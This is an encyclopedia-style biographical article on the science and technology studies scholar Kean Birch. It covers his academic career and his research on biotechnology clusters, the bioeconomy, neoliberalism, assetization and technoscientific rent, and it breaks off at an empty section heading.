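# Kean Birch: career and research in science and technology studies

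## Education, academic posts and the move to York University

Kean Birch, a social scientist at York University in Toronto, studies the economics and politics of science and technology. He examines who pays for research, who owns the results, and how owners earn income from them. His early research was on British biotechnology firms. He later studied biofuels, the personal data that large technology companies collect, and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this later work examines how people turn things such as patents or user data into assets, meaning things they own or control for the income they expect from them.

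In his York University staff profile, *Kean Birch*, Birch says he draws on science and technology studies, economic sociology, political economy and economic geography. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make science and technology, and how these shape society and are shaped by it. In *Call for Open Panels*, an invitation to a 2026 conference, Birch stated the field's working premise that science, technology and innovation are not neutral. An STS researcher might, for instance, study how funders, firms, regulators and patients influenced which diseases medicine has studied well.

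Many people in the field use the word "technoscience" for science and technology treated as one activity, together with the money and institutions behind them. The word is useful for describing an industry like biotechnology, where the same laboratory work can produce a journal article, a patent and a company. Political economy is the study of how power, law and institutions shape who produces, owns and gains. A political economist studying a drug patent asks who pushed for the law behind it and who collects the money, as well as whether it encourages research. Economic sociologists study markets as social arrangements, and economic geographers study where economic activity happens and why.

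### Edinburgh, Oxford Brookes and Glasgow

Birch took an MA (Hons) in Sociology (a first degree in Scotland) and an MSc in Technology Studies at the University of Edinburgh. Birch's doctorate, from Oxford Brookes University, is in Planning, the study of how governments guide the development of towns and regions. James Simmie and Chris Hawes supervised the thesis, which Birch submitted in December 2006.

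In *Biotechnology value chains as a case study of the knowledge economy*, Birch (2006) took up the knowledge economy, an idea then popular with governments. Under the definition the British government adopted in 1998, a knowledge economy is one in which producing and exploiting knowledge plays the largest part in creating wealth. The idea had obvious appeal in Britain, which lost more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1996 and 2005. The paper's case study was biotechnology value chains, the steps from research to sale through which a product gains value.

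The thesis starts from the fact that knowledge industries are spread unevenly across regions and countries. This is puzzling because economists have classically treated knowledge as non-rivalrous, since one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, since its producer can hardly stop others from using it. If knowledge had only these properties, the industries should spread fairly evenly. The usual explanation separates codified knowledge, which people can write down and send anywhere, from tacit knowledge, which they hold as skill and experience and which therefore tends to stay where they are. Birch thought that researchers were too quick to infer what kind of knowledge holds firms together from the fact that they cluster.

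Birch mapped the British biotechnology industry's firms, specialist service providers, university departments and public research organizations. He also counted patents, articles and company alliances by region, and ran a survey on where the knowledge behind innovations came from. The industry had four main centres, each of which gave its firms a particular set of local knowledge and access to knowledge from elsewhere. Innovation depended on both, a combination Birch called the "knowledge-space dynamic". He concluded that the knowledge economy, and biotechnology especially, "may not represent the best method for regional development".

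Birch's first post after that was as a research fellow at the University of Glasgow's Centre for Public Policy for Regions. Birch then became a lecturer in the Department of Geography and Sociology at the University of Strathclyde, also in Glasgow, and taught courses on globalisation, neoliberalism and knowledge-based economies. The order of these posts comes from the author note to Birch and Mykhnenko's *The Rise and Fall of Neoliberalism* (2010), a collection of essays on the ideas and policies that make markets the model for organizing society. Vlad Mykhnenko, the co-editor, had held a fellowship at the same Glasgow centre, and Birch had thanked Mykhnenko in the thesis for reading drafts.

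Birch was already combining disciplines before he moved to York. In *The virtual bioeconomy*, Birch (2007) used three to make an argument about British biotechnology. He took from STS the sociologist Michel Callon's claim that economic theories help to make the markets they describe, and tested it on economic geography's theory of industrial clusters. Much of the surrounding debate came from economic sociology.

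### Changes of unit at York

Birch moved to Canada in 2011. A biography at the University of Toronto's Munk School lists him as an associate professor in York's Department of Social Science. It dates from about 2016 or 2017, judging by the publications in it. He taught undergraduates in the Business and Society program and graduate students in STS, sociology and geography. Much of the biography's list of research plans still concerns biofuels and the bioeconomy (an economy based on biological materials and knowledge), but the last item is "rentiership", the capture of value through ownership or control rather than by producing anything new.

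By July 2019 Birch was in York's Department of Geography, according to the affiliation on Birch (2019), an interview in *Sustainability and Low Carbon Futures* about a bioeconomy strategy for Canada. His next change of affiliation looks more like a reorganization than a new job. Around 2020 York created a Faculty of Environmental and Urban Change, and York University names the Department of Geography and the Faculty of Environmental Studies as the new faculty's two main predecessors. Carleton University's *Kean Birch*, a project page written after his 2020 book on assets, lists him as an associate professor in the new faculty and a member of the graduate program in STS.

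The environmental faculty suited Birch's research on biofuels and low-carbon technology, but much of his work there had nothing to do with the environment. York University's *Kean Birch*, a collection of the faculty's posts about him, includes a project on rentiership that ran from 2018 to 2023 with a grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal funder for those fields. Birch supervised a master's student in geography, Kasra Babashahiashtiani, who studied where Canada's AI industry was growing. Economic geography carried over easily from biotechnology clusters to AI clusters. DT Cochrane, a postdoctoral researcher with a background in economics, worked with Birch on how the largest technology firms account for personal data and put a value on it.

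Birch most recently moved to the Department of Science, Technology & Society, which teaches STS to undergraduates. It is the first York department on the list whose subject matches the field he writes for. He was there by November 2024, and York now lists him as a full professor. He was promoted after the Carleton page, so some time after 2020. As far as one can tell from the dates, the move coincided with the research chair he now holds.

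### The Institute for Technoscience & Society

York set up the Institute for Technoscience & Society in 2022, with Birch as its first director. York University's *EUC Research Update* (2022), the environmental faculty's newsletter, congratulated him on the appointment that November, and the newsletter reported the launch in March 2023. The institute is formally an Organized Research Unit, which in practice means it brings together researchers who keep their posts in other departments. Its members come from every faculty at York.

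According to the Institute for Technoscience & Society, York has the only Department of Science, Technology & Society in Canada and the country's largest graduate program in STS. From 2007 to 2014, the university was also a main node in Situating Science, a federally funded network for research on science in its human contexts.

The institute is an associated research centre of a much larger program, *Connected Minds: Neural and Machine Systems for a Healthy, Just Society*. York University (2024) puts the size of the whole program at $318.4 million. Other units in the program work on vision, neuroscience, robotics and health. Birch's institute contributes people who study how such technologies affect society and who makes decisions about them.

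YFile, York's news service, described four research clusters in 2024:

- Technoscientific Injustices, on how new science and technology affect different social groups and how to make them fairer.
- Technoscientific Economies, on which kinds of innovation different kinds of economy promote. Birch's own research belongs most obviously here.
- Technoscientific Pasts & Futures, on how the history of science and technology bears on the futures that people imagine and the policies they make.
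- Technoscientific Bodies & Minds, on how prevailing ideas of disease, health risk and care affect society and can reinforce inequality.

Birch and the institute use "technoscience" to mean the thing they study, and the cluster titles make little sense otherwise. The same article instead defines it as the scientific study of how humans interact with technology.

Birch no longer appears to be director of the Institute for Technoscience & Society, although York's pages are inconsistent. He held the post in November 2024, when Denielle Elliott, an anthropologist of medicine and science, was deputy director on sabbatical. By December 2025 the institute's *Leadership* page listed Elliott as interim director and Kelly Bergstrom, a scholar of digital games and social media, as interim deputy. It did not list Birch on the executive committee. York University's *Fellows* page, as of June 2026, gives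 Elliott's term as 2025–2026 and lists Birch with the research chair but without the directorship.

However, Birch's staff profile still listed him as director in February 2026, and York's page on its research chairs still does, but both entries look out of date. His signature on the conference invitation, sent in January 2026, lists the chair and the editorial posts but not the directorship. So Elliott directed the institute in 2025–2026, on an interim basis. York had not named a director on the institute's home page by July 2026, and it is unclear whether Elliott stayed on or who took over afterwards.

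### The Ontario Research Chair in Science Policy

A research chair is a professorship that comes with research funding and usually less teaching. Birch's chair is part of a program that the Government of Ontario established. According to York University's *Ontario Research Chairs* page, the provincial Ministry of Colleges and Universities supports the program and the Council of Ontario Universities administers it. York has three of these chairs. Robert Gehl holds the one in digital governance for social justice, and Teshager Dagne holds the one in governing artificial intelligence.

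York University advertised the science policy post on 1 November 2021 as *Ontario Research Chair, Science Policy (Biotechnology & Society or AI & Society)* (2021). It was open to candidates at any professorial rank who had a doctorate in STS or a related field and a research program in science policy that dealt with biotechnology and society, AI and society, or both. The chair had a renewable five-year term, with endowment money for annual research costs and release from some teaching. The chairholder would still teach, including general science courses for students from other subjects, and would eventually work from a new campus in Markham, north of Toronto, alongside the other two chairs.

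The alternative in the title suited Birch well because he had spent roughly the first half of his career on biotechnology and was by then working on data and AI. He may not have had the job in mind from the start. In January 2022, three weeks after applications closed, he was forwarding the advertisement for the other two chairs to colleagues elsewhere (Birch, 2022, *YorkU Jobs*).

The chair was due to start on 1 July 2022, but Birch seems to have started later. York University's *EUC Research Update* (2023) still described him as a professor in the environmental faculty in March 2023, and its April issue listed his work among the faculty's publications. By November 2024 he was signing as Ontario Research Chair in Science Policy on the institute's website. He probably took up the chair between the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2024. If York kept to the advertised terms, the first five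 years will end in 2028 or 2029.

### Editing, visiting posts and the 2026 conference

Birch co-edits *Science as Culture*, an international STS journal from Taylor and Francis. He was an associate editor at the time of the Munk School biography and had become co-editor by November 2022. He also founded and edits the Technoscience & Society book series at University of Toronto Press. The editorial boards listed on his York profile span a range of fields, as his degrees and departments do. They include *Science, Technology & Human Values*, which is one of the central STS journals, *Progress in Economic Geography*, the biology journal *OMICS*, and an engineering journal on technology and society. Outside York, he has been a visiting scholar at Copenhagen Business School and at the Munich Center for Technology & Society, part of the Technical University of Munich.

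Birch became a chair of the 2026 annual conference of the Society for Social Studies of Science, a scholarly society for STS, alongside Alison Harvey and Sergio Sismondo. They scheduled it for 7–10 October in Toronto, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the society's annual meeting, and chose the theme "TechnoPower". The invitation to propose panels contains warnings about "the assetization of knowledge", meaning its conversion into assets, and a "technoscientific capitalism" that puts market logic and elite control into universities and research. Birch uses both terms in his books. He had a say in the invitation's wording, so their appearance there is weak evidence that the wider field has adopted them, but the society did send them to everyone it invited to take part.

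## Research on the bioeconomy and on neoliberalism

### Life science firms and their regions

Birch ended his thesis doubting that biotechnology could be a basis for regional development. He then studied the question in Scotland with Andrew Cumbers, a geographer at the University of Glasgow, in a project funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. The business scholar Michael Porter had defined a cluster as a geographic concentration of firms, suppliers and bodies such as universities that compete but also cooperate. The idea appealed to British governments because it suggested that they could encourage innovation by building up local strengths and contacts. In *Beyond Clusters*, Birch and Cumbers (2009) asked how far this held for "less-favoured regions", which had lost their old industries and often lacked the investors and infrastructure for new ones.

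They followed the commodity chain, from basic research through testing and manufacturing to sale, and recorded where each firm's partners were at each step. In 2008 they mapped about 600 Scottish organizations. They then surveyed the roughly 190 firms that used biological techniques to develop products or intellectual property, and 74 replied. They also interviewed 19 people from these firms and 13 from government agencies, investors' groups and similar bodies.

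The firms reported 898 relationships with other organizations, about 12 each. Scottish partners were most common early in the chain, and foreign partners became more common as a product neared the market. Only 4% of firms had a research and development relationship with another Scottish life science firm, which does not fit well with the idea that neighbouring firms learn from each other. Only a quarter of the firms had begun as spin-offs from universities or public research organizations. Distance also mattered less than one might expect, since most relationships with foreign partners were close and collaborative, though Scottish ones were slightly more so.

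Birch and Cumbers used the interviews to explain how a small firm manages partners so far away. In what they called "governance upscaling", the firm adopts international quality standards early, so that a manufacturer in the Netherlands can trust its data without knowing its staff. In "governance downscaling", the firm patents its knowledge or keeps it secret, because a large company would have no reason to pay for something it could take. The large company also gains, since the small firm carries most of the risk that the research will fail.

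Public agencies such as Scottish Enterprise paid for much of the early work, and Scotland had unusually well-organized business angels, wealthy individuals who invest in new firms. When a Scottish firm was sold, the angels could invest the proceeds in another. But there was little venture capital, and the main markets were elsewhere, so growing firms often moved or sold out to foreign buyers. A region could therefore produce successful firms and still lose much of the income. The survey shows that Scottish firms depended on distant partners. However, it covers one region in one year, and Birch and Cumbers had no matching survey of a richer region such as Cambridge, so it doesn't show that firms in richer regions depended less on distant partners.

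Birch (2016) kept "Beyond clusters" as the subtitle of *Innovation, Regional Development and the Life Sciences*. The chapters cover the geography of the UK industry, governance in Scotland, European policy and global finance, and the Scottish chapter probably draws on the work with Cumbers. Birch divided earlier explanations into those centred on firms and their collaborations and those centred on wider systems of innovation. Birch combines the two and adds money and policy to examine who captures the value as well as where innovation happens.

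Birch had studied the European side with Les Levidow and Theo Papaioannou of the Open University, moving beyond medicine to farming, forestry and biofuels. Their 2010 paper *Sustainable Capital?* examined the "knowledge-based bio-economy", the European Union's name for an economy that would grow by applying biological knowledge to natural resources. Groups called European Technology Platforms developed the idea, and their proposals shaped public research priorities. Birch and his co-authors described the result as the "neoliberalization" of nature and knowledge, chiefly through intellectual property. They also objected that supporters of the bio-economy sometimes treated getting more out of each plant or organism as the same thing as using resources efficiently, and argued that commercial success would still depend on labour.

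### The dispute over biovalue and biocapital

In 2006, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defined the bioeconomy as economic activity that uses the "latent value" in biological products and processes. Several STS scholars, though much more critical of the industry, also wrote as if value lay inside living material. Birch and David Tyfield, a social scientist at Lancaster University, challenged them in *Theorizing the Bioeconomy* (2013). They published a shorter German version in *Biowert, Biokapital* (2015).

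They dealt mainly with four writers:

- Catherine Waldby coined "biovalue" for the extra vitality that biotechnology obtains from marginal living material, such as leftover tissue, and makes available to other people. Waldby saw two incentives for producing it, better health and sales.
- Nikolas Rose adopted the term and wrote of extracting a surplus from life itself. Rose tied this surplus to ethical values, such as people's hopes for their health.
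- Kaushik Sunder Rajan popularized "biocapital". Here the emphasis is on speculation, because firms raise money on promises about future treatments and future patients.
- Melinda Cooper linked the capacity of living things to regenerate with the apparent capacity of finance to grow without limit. Cooper called the result "life as surplus".

Umbilical cord blood illustrates the dispute. Hospitals used to throw it away, but some now store it because its stem cells can treat disease. Birch and Tyfield first pointed out that if vitality already exists in surplus, nobody should need to produce it or pay for it. Someone has to make a thing scarce before it commands a price, for instance by patenting a technique, and "biovalue" does not explain how that happens.

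Birch and Tyfield then asked what the prefix "bio" adds. Cord blood is worth nothing to a buyer until skilled people have collected, tested and preserved it. The four writers took terms like "surplus value" and "capital" from Marx's political economy, in which labour is the source of value, so one could just as well speak of "knowledge value". Birch and Tyfield also thought that Rose and others conflated two meanings of the word, value as price and values as what people care about. They accepted the plural "biovalues" for the second meaning, since people's feelings about health and life affect what they buy. They also doubted that vitality was the right theme, because most research in the life sciences starts from a disease. Birch had earlier called this a "logic of morbidity".

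Their objection to Sunder Rajan and Cooper concerned speculation. The price investors pay for a share in a biotechnology company depends on the income they expect and on what they think others will later pay for the share. Most such companies had never sold a biological product, so product sales could hardly be the main source of their value.

As an alternative, Birch and Tyfield proposed the concept of economic rent, which is income from owning something in excess of what producing it requires. They built on Christian Zeller's account of patents as monopolies over knowledge. A patent holder can charge others for using an invention, and so obtain a share of the value that workers created elsewhere, for example in Chinese factories. The patent is then more an asset than a commodity, because its owner keeps it for the income rather than making it mainly to sell. Asset prices also depend heavily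 on expectations. When people buy because they expect prices to rise, their buying raises prices further, which can lead to a bubble.

Both authors drew on earlier work in the article. Tyfield had reviewed Cooper's book and complained that she used "surplus" to mean several unconnected things. He had also studied how companies and universities pushed for TRIPS, the global agreement on intellectual property. Birch had written on how firms and governments made markets for biotechnology.

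Waldby, Rose, Sunder Rajan and Cooper do not seem to have published a direct reply, but later research suggests how their approach could be defended. *Unexpected tissue and the biobank that closed*, a study of a human tissue collection, used Waldby and Robert Mitchell's account of how the same tissue can fall under several competing systems of value. A sample may be waste to a surgeon and a research resource to a biobank. Treating ethical and economic value together is useful in such a study because the researcher wants to explain the conflict between them. *Unpacking the Concept of Bioeconomy* draws on both biovalue and assetization, so at least some researchers do not think they have to choose between the two.

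Birch and Tyfield's argument also relies on Marx's view of labour, which many readers do not share. Their point about investors is valid without it, and Birch developed that point further.

### Why a firm without products can be worth a great deal

In 2014 the stock market value of the world's biotechnology industry passed US$1 trillion, but the life sciences' products and revenue had not grown in proportion over the previous four or five years. In *Rethinking Value in the Bio-economy*, Birch (2017) tried to explain this gap. In June and July 2012 he had interviewed thirteen people who financed British life science firms or did work related to that financing, including venture capitalists, stockbrokers and a lawyer.

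The explanation starts with capitalization, the practice of turning expected future income into a price today. Under the usual method, discounted cash flow, an investor estimates the earnings *E* for each future year and reduces them by a discount rate *r*, because later and riskier money is worth less now:

*V* = *E*₁/(1 + *r*) + *E*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *E*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Suppose a firm with no sales owns a patent on a possible drug. If the drug works, a large company will pay £50 million a year in royalties for ten years, starting six years from now. At a discount rate of 12%, those royalties are worth about £160 million today. If the drug has a one-in-five chance of working, the patent is worth about £32 million. If a good trial result raises that chance to one in two, the patent is worth about £80 million, even though the firm still has nothing to sell. These invented figures show why news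 about an asset can change a firm's value so much.

Birch argued that calculations like this help to create the value they appear to measure, since investors act on them and there is no true price to discover. Different buyers also arrive at different valuations. One broker told him that a drug company would usually pay more for a biotechnology firm than stock market investors would. A venture capitalist was looking for firms that, whatever their revenue, a large company would buy to keep their technology away from a competitor.

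Investors could therefore make money without waiting for a drug. Like other researchers before him, Birch compared biotechnology finance to a relay race, in which each investor tries to raise the firm's value and pass it on. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski had compared biotechnology firms to Ponzi schemes, in which early investors collect money from later ones. Birch thought "reverse Ponzi" was more accurate, because the last private investor before the firm is sold or goes public takes either the largest return or nothing, while the earliest backers gain least. According to one broker, many firms had adjusted by licensing their best drug candidates to large companies for royalties, and no longer tried to pay for late-stage trials themselves.

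Birch gave more attention than most STS scholars to what managers do after a firm receives investment. A listed company must disclose anything likely to move its share price significantly, and one lawyer put the threshold at roughly 5 to 10%. Small firms had no sales figures to report, so they tried to keep investors interested with news of patents and partnerships. However, the lawyer noted that a firm cannot disclose the results of a clinical trial until it ends, even though shareholders most want news while it is running. Knowledge was also harder to keep than the accounts might suggest. When a firm went bankrupt, its patents usually sold for very little because the people who understood them had left.

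The trillion-dollar figure overstates the puzzle. Birch acknowledged that ten American firms accounted for US$600 billion of it, and that the industry's profits came largely from a few very large companies, such as Amgen, which did sell drugs. His account fits small firms much better. Even there, royalties eventually depend on somebody selling a medicine, so hopes for products still matter to investors, though indirectly.

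Birch also changed his position in the article. In 2013 he and Tyfield had held that labour creates value and rent redistributes it. By 2017 he was treating value as the outcome of what investors, accountants, lawyers and managers do, with no underlying source in labour or biology. He told STS scholars they would need to learn some accounting.

### Biofuels and policy in Canada

Physical properties mattered more in Birch's work on energy. In *Rethinking 'Drop-in' Biofuels*, Birch and Calvert (2015) examined biofuels that are supposed to work in existing pipelines and engines with few or no changes. Older biofuels often do not. Ethanol, for example, absorbs water and can damage pipelines built for petrol. Drop-in fuels could allow a change of energy source without the expense of replacing existing infrastructure and engines, and governments and industry were working to develop them.

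Birch and Kirby Calvert, a geographer of renewable energy, thought the name was misleading. A fuel's physical characteristics help determine who can produce it and what kind of energy system a society can build. Crops and wood are bulky and spread over large areas, so collecting them raises questions about land and transport that an oil well does not. Even a fuel that behaves exactly like petrol in the tank has a different supply chain. This is compatible with Birch's argument about finance, because chemistry limits what a fuel can do but does not set the share price of the company that owns the process.

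In *Emergent Imaginaries and Fragmented Policy Frameworks in the Canadian Bio-Economy*, Birch (2016) studied Canada's plans to replace petroleum-based energy, chemicals and products with biological ones. Most earlier research on such plans had dealt with the European Union. Birch examined how Canadian policy visions defined the bio-economy and what policies followed from each definition. He found that the visions were still forming and that people disagreed about them, and he attributed the fragmentation of Canadian policy to this. These visions also influence government support and funding, so disagreement over definitions can affect which industries receive money.

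### Whether economies were ever neoliberal

Birch had used "neoliberal" fairly freely in his early work. He and Cumbers mentioned "neoliberal imperatives" as one possible cause of the drug industry's falling output, and the European study with Levidow and Papaioannou relied on the concept. In a 2009 article, *Varieties of neoliberalism?*, Birch and the political economist Vlad Mykhnenko, his co-editor on the 2010 essay collection, compared how old industrial regions in Western and Eastern Europe had restructured. The question mark in the title suggests some early doubt that one word could cover both. They later wrote about how the Lisbon Strategy, the European Union's plan for a knowledge economy, related to the growing power of finance.

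By 2015 Birch had turned against the usual story. Birch, in *We Have Never Been Neoliberal*, argued that the economies of Canada, the United States and Britain had not followed neoliberal prescriptions. The book is a polemic for general readers and by no means a defence of those economies, which Birch thought were doing young people serious harm. He pointed to contradictions in three areas:

- Monetarism was the doctrine that governments should control inflation by limiting the growth of the money supply. Governments that tried it in the 1970s ran into problems, and Birch concluded that its principles never carried over into practice.
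- Private monopolies grew although neoliberal theory is supposed to favour free markets. Governments also rescued failing companies after the 2008 financial crisis, when a free market would have let them fail.
- Financialization made the economy depend more on finance and debt. The book ends by urging young people to refuse to pay interest on anything.

Brett Christophers, a geographer at Uppsala University, wrote the most detailed reply, *Monopolizing Neoliberalism Away*. He enjoyed the book but disagreed with all of its main arguments. Against the claim that neoliberal ideas had not driven economic change, he listed policies that he thought plainly put those ideas into effect, including privatization, independent central banks, weaker unions and fewer controls on capital. He accepted that there were other causes too, but said the scholars Birch criticized had never denied that.

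Birch had also argued that neoliberalism changes so constantly that no economy can ever be said to have reached it. Christophers called this silly, because capitalism keeps changing too and nobody concludes that we have never been capitalist. He was just as critical of the advice to avoid debt, arguing that a student who skips university in protest may end up worse off than the students who borrowed.

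Most of the reply concerned monopoly. According to Christophers, monopoly and competition exclude each other only in the idealized model of "perfect competition", where no firm can influence prices. Marx thought that each produces the other, and the economist Edward Chamberlin described markets in which they exist together. Birch himself reported in the book that later neoliberals had come to accept large corporations because they considered them efficient. An economy full of monopolies could therefore still be competitive and neoliberal.

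Christophers has the better argument about monopoly, because Birch was judging real economies by a standard that neoliberals themselves had dropped. But if neoliberalism can include both free markets and monopolies, and can keep changing, it is hard to say what evidence would count against calling an economy neoliberal. This difficulty is the more lasting part of Birch's complaint. Christophers's list of policies partly answers it, because one can check whether a government privatized its railways or made its central bank independent.

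Historians can avoid the problem by studying neoliberalism as a movement with identifiable people, books and think tanks. *Neoliberalism and its hegemonic crisis*, a review essay, takes this approach to recent books, including one by Melinda Cooper. It notes that many hundreds of free-market think tanks still promote the movement's ideas. Historians can trace the think tanks' influence without deciding whether whole economies match the theory.

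Birch continued to write about neoliberalism in *A Research Agenda for Neoliberalism* (2017) and in a later Palgrave book that applied the concept to bio-economies. In the Palgrave book he noted that scholars use the term in so many ways that it can be hard to tell what they mean. He also rejected the idea that neoliberals simply impose markets on nature. A market for biofuel needs crops that farmers can grow and refiners can use, and the prospect of that market in turn affects what farmers plant. He still used the term later, in the title of an article on personal data, "Automated neoliberalism?".

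## The theory of assets and rents in science and technology

In his study of biotechnology finance, Birch explained how a firm could be worth a great deal before it had anything to sell. He then looked for similar cases in other industries with Fabian Muniesa, a researcher at the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation in Paris. In September 2016 they ran a conference panel in Barcelona on how things become assets. In *Assetization* (Birch and Muniesa, 2020), the book that came out of the panel, they defined an asset as something that people can own or control, trade, and capitalize as a stream of income. It could be land, a patent, a skill or a life form. In their view, nothing is an asset by nature, so researchers should ask who turns things into assets and how.

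### How something becomes an asset

Turning something into an asset starts with control, which usually comes from the law, as with a patent. A contract can have a similar effect, as when a company licenses software on certain conditions. Physical design also matters, because a road with a few entrances and exits is easier to charge for than a regional railway with many, and so easier to turn into an asset. Control does not always require ownership, since a company can control access to its customers without owning them.

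Rights over intangible things often give their holders more control than rights over ordinary goods. Birch and Muniesa pointed out that nobody can tell you how to wear a coat you have bought, but a copyright holder can tell you how to use music you have bought, and any copies of it.

To value an asset, experts define its boundaries, measure it, and estimate its future income. They then discount that income to a present value, as investors in biotechnology firms do. The economist Irving Fisher set out this principle in 1906 and 1907. Another economist, Thorstein Veblen, stressed in 1908 that an asset's value reflects what its owner can collect, which may differ from what the asset contributes to production. Birch and Muniesa drew on both economists.

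Once an asset has a value, its owners try to protect and raise that value. They can sue people who use the asset without permission, lobby for stronger rights, or persuade analysts that its prospects have improved.

An invented example shows how much they can gain. If an asset earns the same income *I* every year without end, and investors use a discount rate *r*, its value is

*V* = *I* / *r*

Suppose a patent earns $10 million a year and is worth $125 million at a discount rate of 8%. Its value can rise without a new product. If the owner tightens control, perhaps by making more users pay, and income rises to $12 million, the patent gains $25 million in value, to $150 million. If income stays at $10 million but the discount rate falls to 5%, it gains $75 million, to $200 million.

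Real patents expire, and with twenty years of income left, the three values would be about $98 million, $118 million and $125 million. The lower rate now adds much less, because discounting matters most for income in the distant future. Land lasts indefinitely, so its price is especially sensitive to interest rates.

Birch's theory depends on why an asset's income lasts, and especially on whether competitors can take it away. Discounting alone does not distinguish a rentier from any other owner, since a factory also becomes more valuable when the discount rate falls.

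### Assets and commodities

Producers make a commodity to sell it. If the price of bread rises, bakers make more bread and new bakeries open, which tends to bring the price down. A rise in the price of a plot of land or a copyright does not increase supply in this way, because nobody can make another plot in the same place or legally copy the work without permission. In *Assetization and the 'new asset geographies'* (2024), Birch and Callum Ward, an urban researcher then at Uppsala University, described assets as producing income "without a sale". Owners can also sell assets, but buyers pay for the income they expect to collect.

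The same object can be both a commodity and an asset. In a chapter of *Assetization*, Veit Braun followed wheat seed from breeders to farmers and mills. Wheat that a mill grinds and sells as flour is a commodity, and the sale leaves buyer and seller with no further claim on each other. For the breeder, a wheat variety is an asset, because legal rights over it can bring in income after the seed is sold. Farmers who save part of the harvest and sow it again threaten that income. Because wheat reproduces itself, the breeder needs legal protection against copying, whereas other manufacturers' products are difficult to copy without a factory's machinery.

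Traders sometimes store oil in railcars or tankers until the price rises, which Birch and Ward described as turning a commodity into an asset. But traders still make money by selling the oil, so this does not fit well with the idea of income without a sale.

### The book *Assetization*

The book's main thesis is that the asset has replaced the commodity as the dominant form in technoscientific capitalism, an economy that organizes science and technology around owning assets and drawing income from them. Birch and Muniesa also argued that investment explains this economy better than speculation. In *Assets and assetization in financialized capitalism*, Langley (2021) made a similar case to political economists, who had mostly studied speculation and debt since the 2007–09 financial crisis.

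The editors preferred "asset" to "capital" because scholars have argued for so long about what capital is. They also distinguished assetization from financialization, because people can turn something into an asset without involving financial markets. The chapters cover four groups of cases:

- Knowledge. Hyo Yoon Kang examined patent portfolios, whose value to investors can have little to do with whether anyone uses the inventions. Victor Roy studied drug companies that investors judge by potential future earnings more than by current profits. Another chapter deals with personal data.
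- Infrastructure. Natalia Buier wrote about a disputed high-speed rail program in Spain. Alain Nadaï and Béatrice Cointe studied cooperatives that invested in solar and wind power, where government-guaranteed prices made the income predictable enough to attract investment.
- Nature. Besides Braun's wheat, this group includes Paul Robert Gilbert's study of how investors value mineral deposits, and Les Levidow's criticism of companies that describe nature as "natural capital".
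- Publics. Sveta Milyaeva and Daniel Neyland studied student loans in England and Wales. Counting loans as assets meant the government no longer had to count them as spending, so the choice of discount rate became a policy question.

James Williams's chapter, also on publics, is about social impact bonds. Despite the name, these are contracts under which private investors fund a social service and the government pays them a return if the service meets measured targets. A bond might fund work with former prisoners, with the return depending on how many reoffend. Williams interviewed people who developed and invested in these bonds in Canada, the United States and Britain.

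The difficulty was agreeing on what the service had achieved. Some participants would have stayed out of prison anyway, and a government does not want to pay for those results. Officials therefore favoured randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to receive the service or not and compare the two groups. Investors disliked these trials because they made payment less certain and the service harder to adjust along the way. The contracts took a lot of work to set up, and Williams found that the bonds remained marginal.

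Assetization mostly failed to spread in this field. The editors wrote that almost anything can become an asset given the right arrangements, but here those arrangements were hard to make.

In a review of the book for *Finance and Society*, also titled *Assetization*, Philipp Golka (2021) used the same chapter to question how much the approach explains. Supporters of social impact bonds did similar work in Britain and Germany, but the bonds caught on only in Britain, and only to a limited extent. Golka attributed this to the Treasury's influence over British social policy under Gordon Brown. If so, explaining where the bonds succeeded requires studying institutions and power as well as how people valued them. Golka thought the book described assetization better than it explained it. *Financialization and assetization* proposes filling this gap with ideas about financial power from research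 on financialization.

Golka admired the book overall but found odd omissions. It has no case from high finance, although asset managers are among the most powerful owners of assets, and it largely avoids housing, which would have tested the theory. When Berlin temporarily capped rents, property values did not fall and investors did not lose interest. This seems to conflict with a theory that derives value from income, though buyers may have expected the cap not to last. Germany's constitutional court struck it down in April 2021.

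Golka also wanted a clear outline of the stages of assetization. Birch and Ward later gave a rough one, in which someone encloses a resource so that others cannot use it freely, charges for access, and capitalizes the income at a discount rate. They also discussed housing at some length.

### Tractors and the meaning of rent

Birch had worked out the other half of the theory, on rent, in *Technoscience Rent* (Birch, 2019), an article that appeared online before the book. It begins with press reports that American farmers were buying black-market Ukrainian software to hack their own tractors. After selling the tractors, the manufacturers kept control of the software through copyright and through licences, signed by the farmers, that forbade tampering with it. A farmer could therefore own a tractor and still have no legal right to make some repairs.

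Birch called this an example of rentiership. He defined economic rent as value that people can extract because they own or control a resource, mainly thanks to its productivity, scarcity or quality. These advantages may be natural, like the fertility of soil, or constructed, like the tractor's software and the licence that protects it.

Birch treated rentiership as a practice that uses tools such as patents, exclusivity agreements and investment courts. Many economists instead treat rent as a distortion of a market that would otherwise work normally. This implies that an undistorted market exists for comparison, but markets also depend on property law and contracts. Birch argued that ways of extracting value and kinds of technoscience shape each other. In the case of a tractor whose manufacturer controls repairs, an STS researcher could study how engineers and lawyers established that control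 and whether expected repair income affected the design. In *Introduction*, Birch, Ward and Tretter (2022) extended the definition of rentiership to include the justifications people give for owning and controlling assets.

This approach makes rent harder to measure, however. A manufacturer that spends money developing software expects a return on it. An economist can at least try to estimate what the company would earn with competition and treat the excess as rent. Birch's definition provides no such benchmark, so it shows who has control but not how much of the income is excessive.

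### Neoclassical and Marxist views

Economists have disagreed about rent for more than two centuries, a dispute that Birch and Ward (2023), in *Introduction*, traced back to Adam Smith and David Ricardo. Ricardo explained the rent of a field by how much more it yields than the worst land in use. If a good field yields ten tonnes of grain and the worst yields six for the same work, the landlord of the good field can charge up to four tonnes in rent.

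Neoclassical economists, who explain prices mainly through individual choices and competitive markets, later gave rent a smaller role. John Bates Clark treated land as one factor of production among others, each earning roughly what it contributed. By the mid-twentieth century, rent generally meant income above what a resource could earn in its best alternative use. Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger then focused on "rent-seeking", in which people lobby governments for favours instead of producing anything. In this account, government is usually the source of the problem.

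In Marx's theory of labour, workers produce more value than they receive in wages, and landowners take a share of this surplus as rent without taking part in production. Later Marxist writers studied monopoly rents, including those that come from social arrangements such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods.

A neoclassical economist might recommend letting independent mechanics compete to repair the tractors, expecting the rent to shrink. A Marxist might reply that cheaper repairs would help farmers but would not change how the company treats the workers who build the tractors. Birch shares the Marxists' interest in ownership and power, although by this time he no longer treated labour as the source of value.

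### Whether rentiership is displacing entrepreneurship

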